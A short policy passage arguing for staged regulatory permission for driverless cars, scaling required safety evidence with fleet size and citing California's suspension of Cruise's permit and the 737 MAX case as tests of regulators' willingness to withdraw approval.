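The best argument for early release is that waiting also harms people, and that some of the evidence regulators want can only come from use. The best argument against it is that nobody can confirm a small improvement in advance, so the public would have to trust a company that keeps most of the data. Staged permission addresses much of both arguments and makes a fixed multiple less important. A small, closely watched fleet can reasonably start with good test results and a sound safety case. A company that wants to put hundreds of thousands of cars on the road should have a large measured advantage, because by then it will have driven enough miles to demonstrate one, and a mistake would hurt far more people.

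Letting a system act alone works only if regulators are willing to withdraw permission. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. American regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first fatal crash, although they had estimated that more crashes were likely without a fix, and a second soon followed.
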